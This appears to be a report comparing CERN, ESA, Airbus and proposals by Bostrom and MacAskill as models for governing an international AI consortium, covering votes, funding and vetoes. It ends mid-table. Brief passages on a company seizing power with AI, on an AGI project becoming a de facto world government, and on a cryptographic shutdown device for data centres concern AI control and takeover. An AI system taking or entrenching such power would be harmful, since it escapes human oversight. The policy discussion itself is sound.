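
Article II of the Convention requires that the results of CERN's experimental and theoretical work be published "or otherwise made generally available." It also bars CERN from involvement in work for military requirements. These rules help explain why the members that pay the most accept equal votes. If everyone can read the results, a small state's vote takes nothing away from a large state, and no member has to worry that a partner's army will gain a secret advantage.

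The main result of an AI training run is the set of model weights, which a laboratory would have to publish if it followed CERN's rule literally. The Centre for Future Generations instead wants security measures that protect model weights and guard new algorithms against industrial espionage. Its proposal is therefore closer to a secure facility than to CERN, which is famous for its openness.

A consortium could try to publish its research on safety and testing while keeping the model weights secret. The line would be hard to draw, because a paper that explains how to train a better model also helps competitors. The members would have to agree on who decides each case. The CERN Convention would not help them, because it lets a member withhold information of its own that it considers sensitive for its security but has no similar exception for what CERN itself discovers.

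The American agreement of 2015 has a milder rule. When a party's staff make an invention, either side can ask the other to delay publication while it protects its rights, normally for up to six months. Such a delay could work for AI papers, because their commercial value falls as other laboratories catch up. It would work less well for model weights, because an older model can still be good enough for a cyber attack.

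CERN's rule against military work is no easier to transfer to an AI consortium. CERN can avoid weapons work because armies have little direct use for its accelerators. An AI consortium could refuse military contracts and still produce a model that every member's armed forces want.

### One American vote among many

If the United States joined an AI consortium with CERN's rules and 25 other members, it would have one vote out of 26. Eighteen of the others could approve a programme against its wishes. Its economy is larger than those of CERN's 25 members combined, so without a cap it would pay more than half the budget. Even if budgets also needed a majority by contributions, as in CERN's Finance Committee, the United States could delay a budget but not stop it. The United States accepted an equal vote in Intelsat's Assembly, but that body was largely advisory, while CERN's Council controls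 the budget and the programmes.

The United States was willing to pay without a vote at CERN, but it might not accept so little control over AI, because its bargaining position is stronger. Congress had cancelled America's own large collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, about four years before the 1997 agreement, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1997). American physicists needed the LHC, and about a quarter of the country's experimental high-energy physicists expected to work there. In AI the United States is ahead, so Washington would have little reason to put American models under a council in which Estonia has an equal vote.

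Equal votes are more plausible for a group without the United States, though Germany and Britain might ask for decisions in such a group to require a majority by financial contribution. The United States could then take part as it does at CERN, as an observer that contributes in kind. Its most useful contribution would be chips, and it could stop deliveries even without a vote in the council.

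## ESA and work returned to those who pay

ESA's members have one vote each, like CERN's, but any member can decline to join the programmes that take about four fifths of members' contributions. Each government also expects its own firms to win contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays. European governments signed the founding treaty in Paris on 30 May 1975 to merge an older research organisation with one that developed rockets, and it came into force in 1980. ESA now has 23 members. Slovenia's parliament ratified the same treaty in October 2024, according to *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije* (2024) in the official gazette, Uradni list.

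### Compulsory science and optional programmes

The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations, 1983) requires every member to take part in the science programme, which includes research satellites, and in basic work such as education and studies of future projects. Each member pays a share based on its average national income over three years, up to a maximum of 25% of the total. The Council, on which every member sits, approves these activities by a majority of all members but must agree unanimously on their funding for each five-year period. Towards the end of the third year, it must also agree unanimously on a new five-year total. Any single member, whether Estonia or Germany, can therefore block an increase that all the others want.

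These compulsory activities take about 20% of what members pay, according to ESA's guidance for companies. The rest funds optional programmes, such as rockets, Earth observation and telecommunications. Once the Council accepts an optional programme by a majority of all members, a state takes part unless it formally declines within three months. The participants sign a declaration that sets out the phases, the budget, each state's share and the first sum they must pay. By default, the Convention bases these shares on national income too, but participants can unanimously choose another scale. In practice, each state pays according to its interest in the project.

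The pledges in ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) show how much that interest varies. Six states are funding a more powerful engine for Vega, a light rocket. Italy will pay €139.15 million of the €160.79 million pledged, and France, Germany and Britain will pay nothing. Spain alone is funding a €325 million group of Earth-observation projects.

Optional programmes also helped ESA move into defence. The Convention limits ESA to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and ministers left it unchanged when they gave ESA a mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" in November 2025. Poland made the largest pledge, €55 million, to the first phase of a new programme of Earth observation for security. Britain and Sweden pledged nothing to that phase but remained full members. An AI consortium could also use optional programmes to separate military projects from civilian ones,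 as long as the two did not use the same model.

### Who votes on what

A state has no vote on matters that concern only a programme it has not joined. The main rules, applied to 23 members, are:

| Decision | Who votes | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year money for compulsory activities | All members | Unanimity |
| New members, agreements with non-members, treaty changes | All members | Unanimity |
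| Director General, general budget, rules on sending technology outside the member states | All members | Two thirds of all members (16) |
| Accepting an optional programme | All members | More than half of all members (12) |
| Annual budget of an optional programme | Participants | Two thirds of participants |
| New phase or cancellation of an optional programme | Participants | Two thirds of participants, paying at least two thirds of the money |

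The last rule protects both large and small payers. Italy pays about 87% of the Vega engine programme, so no new phase can start without it. But Italy also needs the votes of three of the other five participants. The Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Switzerland, which together pay less than 2%, could therefore block a new phase, assuming the participants kept the Convention's default rules. The states that wanted to continue could still agree on arrangements for doing so.

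A participant may also withdraw if costs run more than 20% over the agreed budget. It still owes its share of the spending that the participants have approved for the current phase.

### The return coefficient

Geographical return is ESA's rule that a state's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays. ESA measures it with a return coefficient, which is a state's percentage share of the contracts divided by its percentage share of the contributions. Suppose a state pays 20% of a programme with €1 billion in contracts, and its firms win €150 million, or 15%. Its coefficient is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. At the ideal coefficient of 1, its firms would have won €200 million.

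ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, so that one country doesn't get all the research and another only construction work. If €50 million of the state's €150 million in contracts were for simple construction work counted at half its value, the state would have €125 million of a weighted total of €975 million. Its share would fall to 12.8% and its coefficient to 0.64.

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. The Convention set a minimum of 0.8, which the Council may raise but not lower. If a state is below the minimum at a review, the Director General must propose ways to correct the shortfall within a year under the normal contract rules. If the shortfall persists, the Director General must propose measures that override those rules. The state in the example would need another €10 million of the contracts to reach 0.8.

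This procedure applies to a state's overall coefficient, so a result of 0.75 in one programme would not by itself trigger it. But ESA now also calculates the return for each programme, and a state's surplus in one may not offset a shortfall in another. ESA has set minimum returns for each category of programme, though its guidance for companies does not give the numbers. Under the main rule, in force since March 1997, every state's coefficient must reach a set value by the end of a given period. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of that value but does not confirm that it is the current target.

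ESA achieves return coefficients between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. The UK Space Agency put Britain's coefficient at 0.99 at the end of 2024. Even a coefficient of 1 does not return all of a state's money to its firms, because ESA first deducts its own management costs.

ESA also enforces the rule before it signs a contract. Some invitations to bid are open only to firms from named countries, and ESA audits companies to check their nationality. It looks at where a firm has its registered office, decision-makers and research centres, and where the firm will do the work.

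### The Bremen meeting and the dispute over the rule

Ministers met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 and committed €22.3 billion to ESA, the largest sum in its history. That was 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation, according to ESA (2025). Germany pledged €5.07 billion, France €3.6 billion, Italy €3.46 billion and Spain €1.85 billion, about twice its earlier pledge, according to Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers*.

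Member states had expected to vote in Bremen on a revised return policy. In December 2024, a review group of government, industry and ESA representatives had recommended keeping the principle but setting fewer separate return targets and making programmes more flexible. The French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, wanted to go further and told the meeting that Europe "has to give up its pipe dreams, starting with geographic return". Altagrove's *Spain doubles its ESA investment, moves into 4th place*, which reported his remarks, describes France as the only ESA government with this view. ESA's announcement of the results does not mention any change to the rule. In September 2026, Director General Josef Aschbacher still listed "de-bureaucratisation and de-fragmentation" among the priorities he presented to industry (ESA, 2026).

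Critics of the rule say it makes companies choose partners by nationality. Prime contractors have often had to limit their subcontractors to firms from a particular country, and people in the industry often blame this for delays, according to Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024). A 2024 report for the EU by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called the rule a major obstacle to Europe's ability to adapt to changes in the launch market. According to European Spaceflight, Draghi argued that the rigid allocation of contracts hindered efficiency and stifled innovation. Delays to the Ariane 6 rocket had increased such criticism. Eurospace, the association of European space companies, describes fragmentation as inevitable under the system in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* and notes the large control mechanism that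 ESA needs to run it.

This evidence is mostly testimony, and the extra cost is hard to measure because nobody can run the same rocket programme again without the rule. Still, Eurospace's admission is credible because its members receive the contracts.

Eurospace defends the rule on the grounds that it guarantees public money for the space industry and that a replacement is hard to imagine. A minister can justify spending to voters more easily when it supports jobs at a domestic engine factory than when it buys a foreign rocket. Britain makes this case to its taxpayers with a UK Space Agency estimate that each £1 of public money invested in ESA brings £7.49 in benefits to the British economy. The agency manages that spending, so it has an interest in a high figure.

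The Bremen pledges only partly support this defence. Members pledged much more while the rule was in force, but Aschbacher attributed the increase to ministers' feeling that Europe had to catch up in space. About €325 million of Spain's pledge was EU recovery fund money for a project that Spain hired ESA to manage. Britain had almost achieved parity, yet its share of ESA's funding fell from 11.2% to 7.7%, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*. The rule probably makes it easier for a government to pay, but a good return does not ensure that it will.

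### Canada's place outside the membership

Canada takes part in some ESA programmes under a cooperation agreement without being a member state. The Council must approve such agreements unanimously. The participants in each programme then settle the detailed arrangements by a two-thirds majority, and may give the non-member a vote in the Council on matters that concern only that programme. The non-member gets no vote on general matters such as the choice of Director General or the admission of members.

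Canada is a sizeable contributor to ESA. In Bremen it pledged €91.5 million to FutureEO, an Earth-observation programme. That was more than Britain pledged, and only Germany, Italy, France and Spain pledged more. Canada also pledged €75 million to exploration and €30 million to space safety, but nothing to the Vega engine.

For an AI consortium, this status would suit a country that wants to help build one model without accepting the obligations of membership. The United States could join this way if Congress would not approve full membership. It could also have a formal vote on the programmes it paid for, which it does not have at CERN. The smaller members would benefit too, because the United States would have no say over the rest of the consortium's work. But one hostile member could keep a partner out, because the agreement would need unanimous approval.

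### Dividing AI work among the payers

Return rules work best when a project has many separate parts, as a satellite does. An AI consortium could divide some of its spending in the same way.

Data centres that run finished models for users are the easiest part to share out. Each member could host one, and local users would keep their service if a foreign supplier withdrew. Electricity supply could be shared out in the same way, but power costs much more in some countries than in others, so returning work strictly in proportion to contributions would put some data centres in expensive places.

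Evaluation teams, which test models for dangerous abilities and faults, also suit this approach. One country could test for help with cyber attacks and another for help with biological weapons, and two teams could test the same model independently. The risk comes from the second stage of ESA's correction procedure. If a state's shortfall took precedence over the contract rules, the consortium could have to use a weak evaluation team because its country was owed work. Founders should exempt safety testing from any return target.

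Chip supply is much harder to share out, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. ESA's formula would also not show how much money left the consortium, because it counts only contracts placed in member states. Suppose a European consortium spent €6 billion of a €10 billion budget on American chips. A member that paid €2 billion could have a perfect coefficient of 1 if its firms won €800 million of the remaining €4 billion, even though it would get back only 40 cents of work for each euro it paid.

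If the United States were a member, its firms would win most of the contracts. In the hypothetical project from the start of this report, the United States pays 55% and six allies pay the other 45%. If American firms won 80% of the contracts, the allies' combined coefficient would be 20 ÷ 45, or about 0.44. To raise it to 0.8, the consortium would have to move 16% of all contracts from American firms to allied ones, even where the American bids were better.

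The consortium could not divide a single training run among members in proportion to their payments, because the chips and the research team have to stay together. Members could take turns hosting runs, but each move would mean persuading researchers to relocate. The consortium could compensate the other members with construction and power contracts, but ESA's weighting would count much of that work at less than full value because it teaches a country little about building models. Even if members received equal returns in money, one of them could gain nearly all the expertise. Members would therefore have to share the expertise another way, for example by placing their own researchers in the central team.

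ESA's plan for the European Launcher Challenge, which supports new rocket companies, offers a way around some of these problems. Firms choose their partners freely, and the participating states then adjust their contributions to match the results. An AI consortium could pick the best site first and then ask the host to pay more. This would work for a rich host, but a small country with cheap electricity that won 30% of the spending might be unable to pay 30% of the cost. The consortium would then have to choose a worse site or let other members subsidise the host.

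### Opting out of a model

An AI consortium could follow ESA's rules by making its basic work compulsory and each frontier model optional. Every member would help pay for safety research, testing and a shared staff according to its national income. Proposals for new models would go to the full council, and any state could decline to take part within three months. The United States could stay out of a model intended for European public services, for example, and Norway could stay out of one for the armed forces. A state that declined would still vote on the general budget, new members and the compulsory work.

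The arrangement would avoid many vetoes, because a state that disliked a project could leave it to the others. A state could also pay for a model on its own, as Spain does with its Earth-observation projects, and still use the consortium's staff.

However, optional funding can leave a project short of money. In Bremen, members pledged about €2.98 billion of the €3.77 billion ESA wanted for exploration, and the Vega engine got only 61% of its planned budget. ESA can postpone or shrink a lunar mission, but a consortium that could afford only 61% of the chips for a frontier model would have to train for longer or accept a weaker model while competitors moved ahead. The consortium would need a rule that no training run starts until participants have committed its full cost.

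The founders would also have to decide what non-participants receive. Under ESA's Convention, all member states have access to the inventions and technical data that ESA owns, and may use them free of charge for their own purposes. If that rule covered model weights, a member state could decline to pay for a model and still ask for a copy.

Safety is a more serious problem. If Germany stays out of a rocket engine programme, a poor decision about the engine does Germany little harm. A state that stays out of an AI model could still suffer a cyber attack carried out with it, yet under ESA's rules that state could vote only on whether to accept the programme at the start. The Convention offers a partial solution, because non-participants lose their vote only on matters "concerning exclusively" the programme. An AI treaty could state that training a model above a given capability level, releasing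 it or sharing its weights never concerns the participants alone. All members would then vote on those decisions, while the participants kept control of the budget, the contracts and the technical design.

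## Airbus and the company shared by states

Like ESA's members, the founders of Airbus divided the work among countries, but the firms that built the parts also owned the business and shared its profits and losses. Over three decades the owners turned this partnership into an ordinary company with shareholders. In 2013 the governments gave up most of their remaining control over its management.

### From memorandum to partnership

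The British, French and West German governments signed a memorandum on 26 September 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner, the A300, because none of their aircraft makers alone could match the American manufacturers. Britain and France would each do 37.5% of the work and Germany 25%.

Britain withdrew from the Airbus project in April 1969. Its government doubted that airlines would order enough aircraft, and its partners no longer guaranteed that the A300 would have Rolls-Royce engines. The British firm Hawker Siddeley, which was designing the wings, stayed as a subcontractor and paid for its work partly with its own money and partly with a German loan. Britain therefore kept some of the work but had no vote on the project.

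On 18 December 1970 a French and a German company founded Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form in which firms run one activity jointly but remain separate companies. The partners had unlimited liability for its debts. The Spanish firm CASA joined in 1971, and British Aerospace, a state-owned company that had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, joined in 1979.

| Year | France (%) | Germany (%) | Britain (%) | Spain (%) |
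|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 (planned work) | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | – |
| 1970 (ownership) | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| 1971 (ownership) | 47.9 | 47.9 | – | 4.2 |
| 1979 (ownership) | 37.9 | 37.9 | 20 | 4.2 |

After ten years outside, Britain came back with about half the share it had given up.

### Work-share, vetoes and launch aid

Each partner received work roughly in proportion to its shareholding. France built the cockpit and assembled most of the aircraft, Germany made most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain parts of the tail. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) credits this specialisation with making Airbus more efficient while each country kept its industrial expertise.

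Airbus Industrie itself owned almost no factories. It coordinated the work, sold the aircraft, and bought the parts from its own shareholders at negotiated prices. This gave each shareholder a reason to overcharge. If the British partner, with 20% of the shares, raised the price of its wings by $10 million, Airbus's profit would fall by $10 million, but the British partner would bear only $2 million of the loss and gain $8 million overall. Airbus's managers could not easily check such prices because the partners kept their real costs to themselves. An AI consortium that bought computing time or training data from its members' own companies would have the same problem.

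In practice, Airbus could launch a new aircraft only if all the large partners agreed, so any of them could delay a launch. Their governments also had a veto, because they lent much of the development money. The partners launched the A320, later Airbus's best-selling aircraft, in March 1984, after the British government agreed to lend British Aerospace £250 million for it.

The firms repaid these loans, called launch aid, through a levy on each aircraft they sold. If an aircraft sold badly, the state lost its money. American manufacturers called this a subsidy. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit such loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2004 and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, which found that some of the aid broke its rules.

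Governments could finance AI training in the same way, but they would have much less time to recover the money. An airliner can sell for thirty years, while a model may lose most of its customers to a better one within two years. To repay a €2 billion loan in 20 months, a model would have to earn €100 million a month after running costs. Most launch aid for AI would therefore become a grant, and the United States might well bring a trade complaint if the model competed with American ones.

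### One company and the A380's wiring

In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS. The next year EADS and the British partner, by then called BAE Systems, put their Airbus factories and staff into a single company. EADS held 80% and BAE 20%. Managers could now see the costs of every plant and, in principle, move work to wherever it was done best.

The national divisions persisted. The A380, the largest airliner ever built, needed about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring with an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse used. The two sites had used different versions since before the merger and still did after five years of common ownership. When the fuselage sections reached Toulouse, many cables were too short or did not fit. The first delivery, in October 2007, came nearly two years late. EADS expected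 the delays to cut its profits by €4.8 billion by 2010, and two of its most senior executives resigned.

The merged company also divided job cuts among countries. Of the 10,000 cuts Airbus announced in 2007, 4,300 were in France, 3,700 in Germany, 1,600 in Britain and 400 in Spain.

A minority shareholder that no longer trusts the majority can leave if it has a contractual right to sell, as BAE did. BAE could not take over the A380 programme, but it could require EADS to buy its stake. It used that right in 2006, just as the wiring trouble became public, and an independent bank set the price at €2.75 billion, well below what many analysts had expected. In an AI company, such a right would return a government's money, but the government would lose access to the models unless the contract preserved it.

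### The 2013 reform

Under a pact among EADS's main shareholders, the French state and its French partner Lagardère on one side, and the German carmaker Daimler on the other, could nominate directors and block major decisions. The Spanish state had a smaller role. The German government had little formal power in EADS but a great deal of influence, and a planned merger with BAE collapsed in October 2012 largely because it objected.

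The shareholders replaced the pact in the spring of 2013. France and Germany agreed to hold no more than 12% each and Spain about 4%. This kept their combined stake below 30%, the level at which Dutch law would have required them to bid for the whole company (EADS was registered in the Netherlands). The new rules also barred any other shareholder from holding more than 15%. The governments lost the right to nominate directors to the main board or veto its decisions. EADS later took the name Airbus, and by 2026 the French and German states each held about 10%, according to Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*.

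The states kept special powers only over defence. Airbus put its most sensitive French and German military activities into separate national holding companies. Each government may approve or reject three outside directors on the board of its country's holding company, but may not choose them. France also kept special rights over ballistic missiles.

The governments still have some power as shareholders if they vote together. If they held the full 28% that the reform allows and holders of 70% of all shares voted, they would have 28 ÷ 70 = 40% of the votes cast, enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. But the board, not the shareholders, decides whether to build a particular aircraft.

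An AI company could copy the separate holding companies by placing the weights of its most capable model in a subsidiary whose directors the member states had to approve. The parent would sell access under a licence from the subsidiary. Governments would have a say over the dangerous asset but not over prices, products or office locations. The arrangement would also have to cover training, because directors who first saw a model once it was finished would be too late to influence how it was trained.

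### The joint fighter that France and Germany abandoned

Airbus was also one of the main contractors in a European project that had no common company. In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System, a fighter with accompanying drones that would replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighter from about 2040. Spain joined later. Dassault, which builds the Rafale, was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus, for Germany and Spain, was to lead work on the drones. Antena 3 reported an estimated cost of €80–100 billion.

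Dassault and Airbus soon fell out over leadership, intellectual property and the division of revenue. Dassault wanted to be the main manufacturer and, according to the German broadcaster ZDF, cited by Antena 3, refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information. The Vietnamese site Soha's *Tranh chấp giữa Dassault và Airbus khiến tiêm kích FCAS chính thức* described Germany as insisting on earlier agreements that promised both sides equal participation. In March 2026, Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, said Airbus was the one breaking the original deal, according to AFP's *France's Dassault accuses Airbus of sabotaging European aircraft project* (2026).

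The governments also disagreed about the aircraft. In February the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that France needed a fighter able to carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and that Germany did not. President Macron's office replied that the three countries' needs had not changed and had included the French deterrent from the start, as AFP's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) reported. Airbus offered to support two separate fighters, but Trappier rejected the idea.

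Germany and France abandoned their joint fighter on 8 June 2026 (Rinke, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, Reuters, 2026), eight years after Airbus and Dassault had agreed to work together (*FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, Aviation Week, 2026). Cooperation may continue on the "combat cloud", a network linking aircraft, drones and sensors. By 2 July the dispute had spread to the Eurodrone, when Trappier accused Airbus of trying to exclude Dassault from that project (Singsit, *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project*, 2026).

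*Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rose, 2026) blames the industrial rivalry between Dassault and Airbus. This fits the statement by Macron's office that Berlin saw no way to put more pressure on the companies. Neither government controlled them. The Dassault family owns most of Dassault, and the French and German stakes in Airbus carry no power over its management. Airbus owns about a tenth of Dassault, but that stake was too small to let it settle the dispute. Merz's objection suggests another cause, that the two air forces need different aircraft, and a common company would not have changed that.

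AI companies that joined a consortium by contract alone would be in Dassault's position. They would still compete with each other outside the project, so each would have a reason to withhold its most valuable training methods. A merger would remove that reason, but the companies would have to give up their independence, and Mistral or Cohere might refuse. Civil airliners also had an advantage that the fighter lacked, because airlines in different countries want much the same aircraft. An AI consortium would have that advantage if its members all wanted a general model for their economies, but not if some wanted a weapon.

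### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company" for middle powers, among them Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and France. Each country would choose at least one national body to take part, such as the private company Mistral or Japan's public laboratory RIKEN. These bodies would jointly train base models, share compute and sell access under one brand. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these bodies to national airlines, which buy Airbus aircraft and fly them under their own brands.

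They want to begin modestly, since usable open models already exist. They estimate that ten people, two laboratories and about $150,000 of computing time could produce a first product in three months. They consider a leading frontier model, which would cost about $2 billion, the wrong place to start. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht instead wants middle powers that seek full independence to compete at the frontier. Starting small makes the project easier to approve, but a small product built on existing open models would give little help to a country that lost access to the best American ones.

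Tan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison with Airbus. In the 1960s a small number of airlines and air forces, many of them state-owned, bought airliners, so European governments could promise orders in advance. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and governments could influence only part of the demand. Aircraft programmes also lasted decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. They conclude that governments would have to help mainly through compute, talent and base models.

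To reduce political interference, the proposal would drop one of Airbus's oldest rules, permanent national quotas for contributions, and let managers decide by customers' needs. It also calls for milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails. But member governments would press for a share of the work anyway, as the allocation of Airbus's job cuts suggests, so the founding contract would need to protect managers from that pressure.

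The proposal leaves open the consortium's legal form, which would determine what a minority member could block. After an Airbus-style merger, a state with 10% of the shares could block almost nothing on its own unless the founders wrote special rights into the articles of association. A cooperative could give each member one vote regardless of its financial contribution, as CERN does. In a federation, a national laboratory could refuse to contribute its own staff or chips, but the others could train the model without it. Tan and colleagues think a purpose-built form is the most likely choice.

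Open release would weaken all these vetoes. According to an October 2025 article in the Taipei Times, the proposed laboratory would make its base models freely available. Nobody can take back published weights, so a minority with safety concerns would need a veto before release, and preferably before training.

### Foreign shareholders in American laboratories

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping the existing companies and letting investors and governments around the world buy shares in them. He describes one or several listed corporations, probably American, with a host government that would regulate safety and promise not to seize them. He presents the model as an improved version of the present situation and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

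One argument for it is speed, since private investors could supply most of the money, nobody would need a new treaty, and the companies' present owners would have less reason to resist. Bostrom also thinks that a foreign shareholder has stronger legal protection than a treaty partner. Britain helped build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended it with the McMahon Act in 1946. When a statute contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts must apply the statute. The US Constitution, however, requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreigners can sue for it.

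That protection covers the value of the shares, but allies are mainly worried about access. If Dutch pension funds had owned a fifth of Anthropic in June 2026, the export-control order would still have cut off Dutch users, and a court would probably not have treated the order as a seizure of property. Bostrom accepts that the United States may restrict foreign sales of advanced AI, and says that fear of such restrictions would lead rivals like China to continue their own projects. The same fear gives allies a reason to continue theirs.

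Foreign owners might also get few votes. Bostrom suggests that a single country could buy up to perhaps 20% of the company, and he gives an example of a structure with three classes of shares carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. The second and third classes might be sold only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders could receive the third. In an invented company with 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third, the third class would have 1% of the shares but 10 billion of the 11.8 billion votes, or 85%. A country that owned 20% of the company entirely in first-class shares would have 1.7% of the votes.

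Even with one vote per share, a 20% holder could not stop a training run. Under American company law, the directors decide such matters. Shareholders vote mainly on the directors and on changes such as mergers, which normally need a simple majority. British Aerospace also held 20% of Airbus in 1979, but it could hold up a new aircraft because the partners had to agree and it made the wings. The US government could reduce a foreign owner's influence further. Bostrom notes that American reviewers of foreign investment can cap holdings in sensitive companies and limit foreigners' voting rights and access to information.

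If the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and shareholders can sue if they neglect it. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, allows such suits only by shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. A government could easily qualify, but a lawsuit takes months and courts usually defer to directors.

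Readers raised other objections when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. One said that he had turned down an early investment in Anthropic for fear of adding to the danger, and that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for people who had made AI riskier. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily but should not confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. Another reader worried that company insiders would build models that favoured themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and university heads abuse their positions too. That is a fair point, but it gives small shareholders no more protection.

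When asked what would stop a company from trying to take power with its AI, Bostrom said that a dangerous project needs the consent of both the company and the host government, so either can veto it. Foreign governments have no such veto, but they can regulate what the company sells on their territory or, as a last resort, seize a data centre there.

Bostrom describes a device that would let foreign governments shut down American data centres directly. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut them down. He proposes the device to protect investors against expropriation, but it could also enforce a shared safety rule. But the data centres would be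 on American soil, where the government could order engineers to remove the device.

A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over listed decisions, would be simpler. Bostrom mentions it only in a footnote, and warns that a government-held one can amount to a mild form of nationalisation. Allied governments could ask for a golden share that covered only the training and release of models above a set capability level. Their veto would bind the company's directors, although Congress could still pass a law overriding it.

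## A draft treaty for an American-led AI project

Bostrom would leave AI with private companies and let allies buy shares in them. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the 2025 report on Intelsat, would have governments own the project together under a treaty. He published his plan, "Intelsat for AGI", with a draft treaty in plain English, on 26 January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The basic bargain, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that the United States would run the project day to day and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought does not plan to develop the idea further.

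MacAskill defines AGI more strictly than the 2025 report did, as AI that can do both physical and mental work more cheaply than people at any skill level.

### Founders, buyers and outsiders

The plan has nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes, which already share secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to the chip industry. The 2025 report suggested limiting the project to the Five Eyes, which would have excluded these four.

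MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could buy a stake as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get a discount in return for chip factories. China could also buy a stake, but he assumes the United States would refuse it as a founder. The draft also invites the European Union and companies worth more than $1 trillion.

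France would not be a founder either, but it could join by buying equity. It would have a strong reason to, because the draft lists the right to buy advanced AI chips among the benefits of membership. If France stayed out, Mistral might not be able to buy the chips it needs.

Countries outside the project would get benefits if they remained "in good standing". They would have to show that they had not trained a model above the treaty's size limit without permission, and they must not have attacked a member, including by cyber attack. They could then buy access to models that the project opened to outsiders and trade in products made with AI. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. A country that broke the conditions would lose all of these benefits, including any AI-related trade.

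Countries in good standing would also receive 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Suppose that 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified and that the project paid out $100 billion in profit. A country of 100,000 people would receive about $26 million, or $264 a person, while a country of 1.4 billion would receive about $900 million, or 64 cents a person.

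Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why outsiders need such benefits. If AI systems quickly improved their successors, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. Countries that expected this might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb data centres. Money and promises could calm them, but outsiders could not enforce the promises, and the members would decide who was in good standing.

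### The training ban and the contracted laboratory

The plan's summary bans all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations if the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a million billion calculations a second, would reach that limit in about 116 days. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

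The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would own the results. Companies could hold equity but not vote. Unlike Comsat, the contractor would therefore have no votes on its own proposals.

MacAskill wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. The larger runs would also bring AGI forward. He accepts this because he expects AI systems to do most of the research on safety, and he wants the extra time to come after such systems exist. The argument depends on a large lead. If China kept pace outside the project, the members would have sped up a race without gaining time to pause.

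The cost would be a serious obstacle. MacAskill projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Members would invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight founders other than the United States would together owe $150 billion for such a run. That is more than five times what ESA's members pledged in Bremen. They would owe more if the paying members had to cover the 10% of equity given to outsiders.

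Half of the computing power would be in the United States. The summary spreads the rest among the other founders, but the draft treaty puts it "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". Because the United States is a founding member, the literal wording would allow all of the computing power to be on American soil. The drafters would need to add the word "other" to match the summary.

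### Who could pass a major decision

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Later members could buy 23% in stages, and the last 10% would be for countries in good standing. Votes would follow equity. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These would include budgets and the start of each training run, because the draft doesn't list either as a major decision. The project's safety policy, however, would need two thirds of the votes.

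Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include the choice of laboratory, the limits on how the AI is designed to behave, deployment, the release of weights and changes to the treaty. The other members could never hold more than 48% of the votes, so the United States could veto any decision.

Whether it could also pass major decisions alone depends on two points that MacAskill leaves open. He does not say whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, or whether equity without votes counts towards the total. The table shows the American share if only equity with votes counts:

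| Who has bought the 23% | US share if the 10% carries votes | US share if it does not |
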